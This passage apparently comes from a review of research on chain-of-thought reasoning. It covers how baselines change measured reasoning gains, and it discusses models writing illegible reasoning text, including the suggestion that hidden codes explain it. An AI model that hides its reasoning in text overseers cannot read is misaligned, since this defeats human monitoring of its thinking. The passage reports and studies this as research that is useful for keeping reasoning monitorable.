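This was common in the main group of 29 models with downloadable weights. The average model exceeded 16 tokens in 43% of its requested answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, and in 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Some long answers only repeat the question, but a language model that judged a sample found a real step towards the answer in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models wrote at length a third of the time.

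The most accurate of the 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from written reasoning.

| Questions | Long requested answers | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |

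With the first comparison, Qwen4-Max seems hardly to need written reasoning for competition maths. With the second, its reasoning text is worth 16 points. Ariel and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. If long requested answers are as accurate as answers with reasoning, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

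where w is the share of long answers. For MATH-500 this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, because many of the correct answers are long names, so a long answer is not a sign of reasoning there.

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. In about one in five pairs of models, the model with the larger gain over requested answers had the smaller gain over forced ones. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were 10 points more accurate than another's gained about 11 points more from reasoning. When gains were measured against requested answers, the same advantage in accuracy came with almost no extra gain. The stronger models in this group, most of which had at most 35 billion parameters, therefore gained more from writing out their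 reasoning, but the usual comparison with requested answers didn't show this. The result is compatible with the expectation that the same reasoning helps a stronger model less, because stronger models also write better reasoning.

Some older results may be less affected. When the researchers first gave the models five example questions with only the final answers, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Wei and colleagues used similar examples to get direct answers in the comparison that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, so those answers probably contained little reasoning.

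Forced answers may understate what a model can do internally, because starting a model's reply for it is unusual, and doing so changed one model's answers oddly. But the average accuracy of forced answers on GSM8K stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request, while requested answers changed a good deal. The problem is also becoming harder to avoid, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off.

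### Text that people cannot read

A model can need its reasoning text without writing it in a form that people understand. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from readable English when training rewarded only outcomes, and warn that much more training of this kind could also make reasoning text less readable.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the legibility of reasoning text from 14 models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning became less legible as the questions got harder. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" before answering.

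To see whether the unreadable parts mattered, Jose had the models answer using only the legible parts of their texts. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the models were using the unreadable parts, but deleting passages also makes a text shorter and more disjointed, which could itself lower accuracy. When models answered the same questions repeatedly, their less legible attempts did about as well as the others. Jose considers several explanations for the unreadable text, including hidden codes, accidents of training, and tokens that once helped the model but no longer do.

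Some of the garbled text may come from a fault in how someone ran the model, in which case it would be little evidence of how the model reasons. When the software that runs DeepSeek-R1 is badly set up, for example, the model can produce strings of unrelated words in its ordinary replies as well as in its reasoning. Leading models did well on Emmons and colleagues' readability ratings, but the text about the cosine of 23,423 would easily do well on them too.
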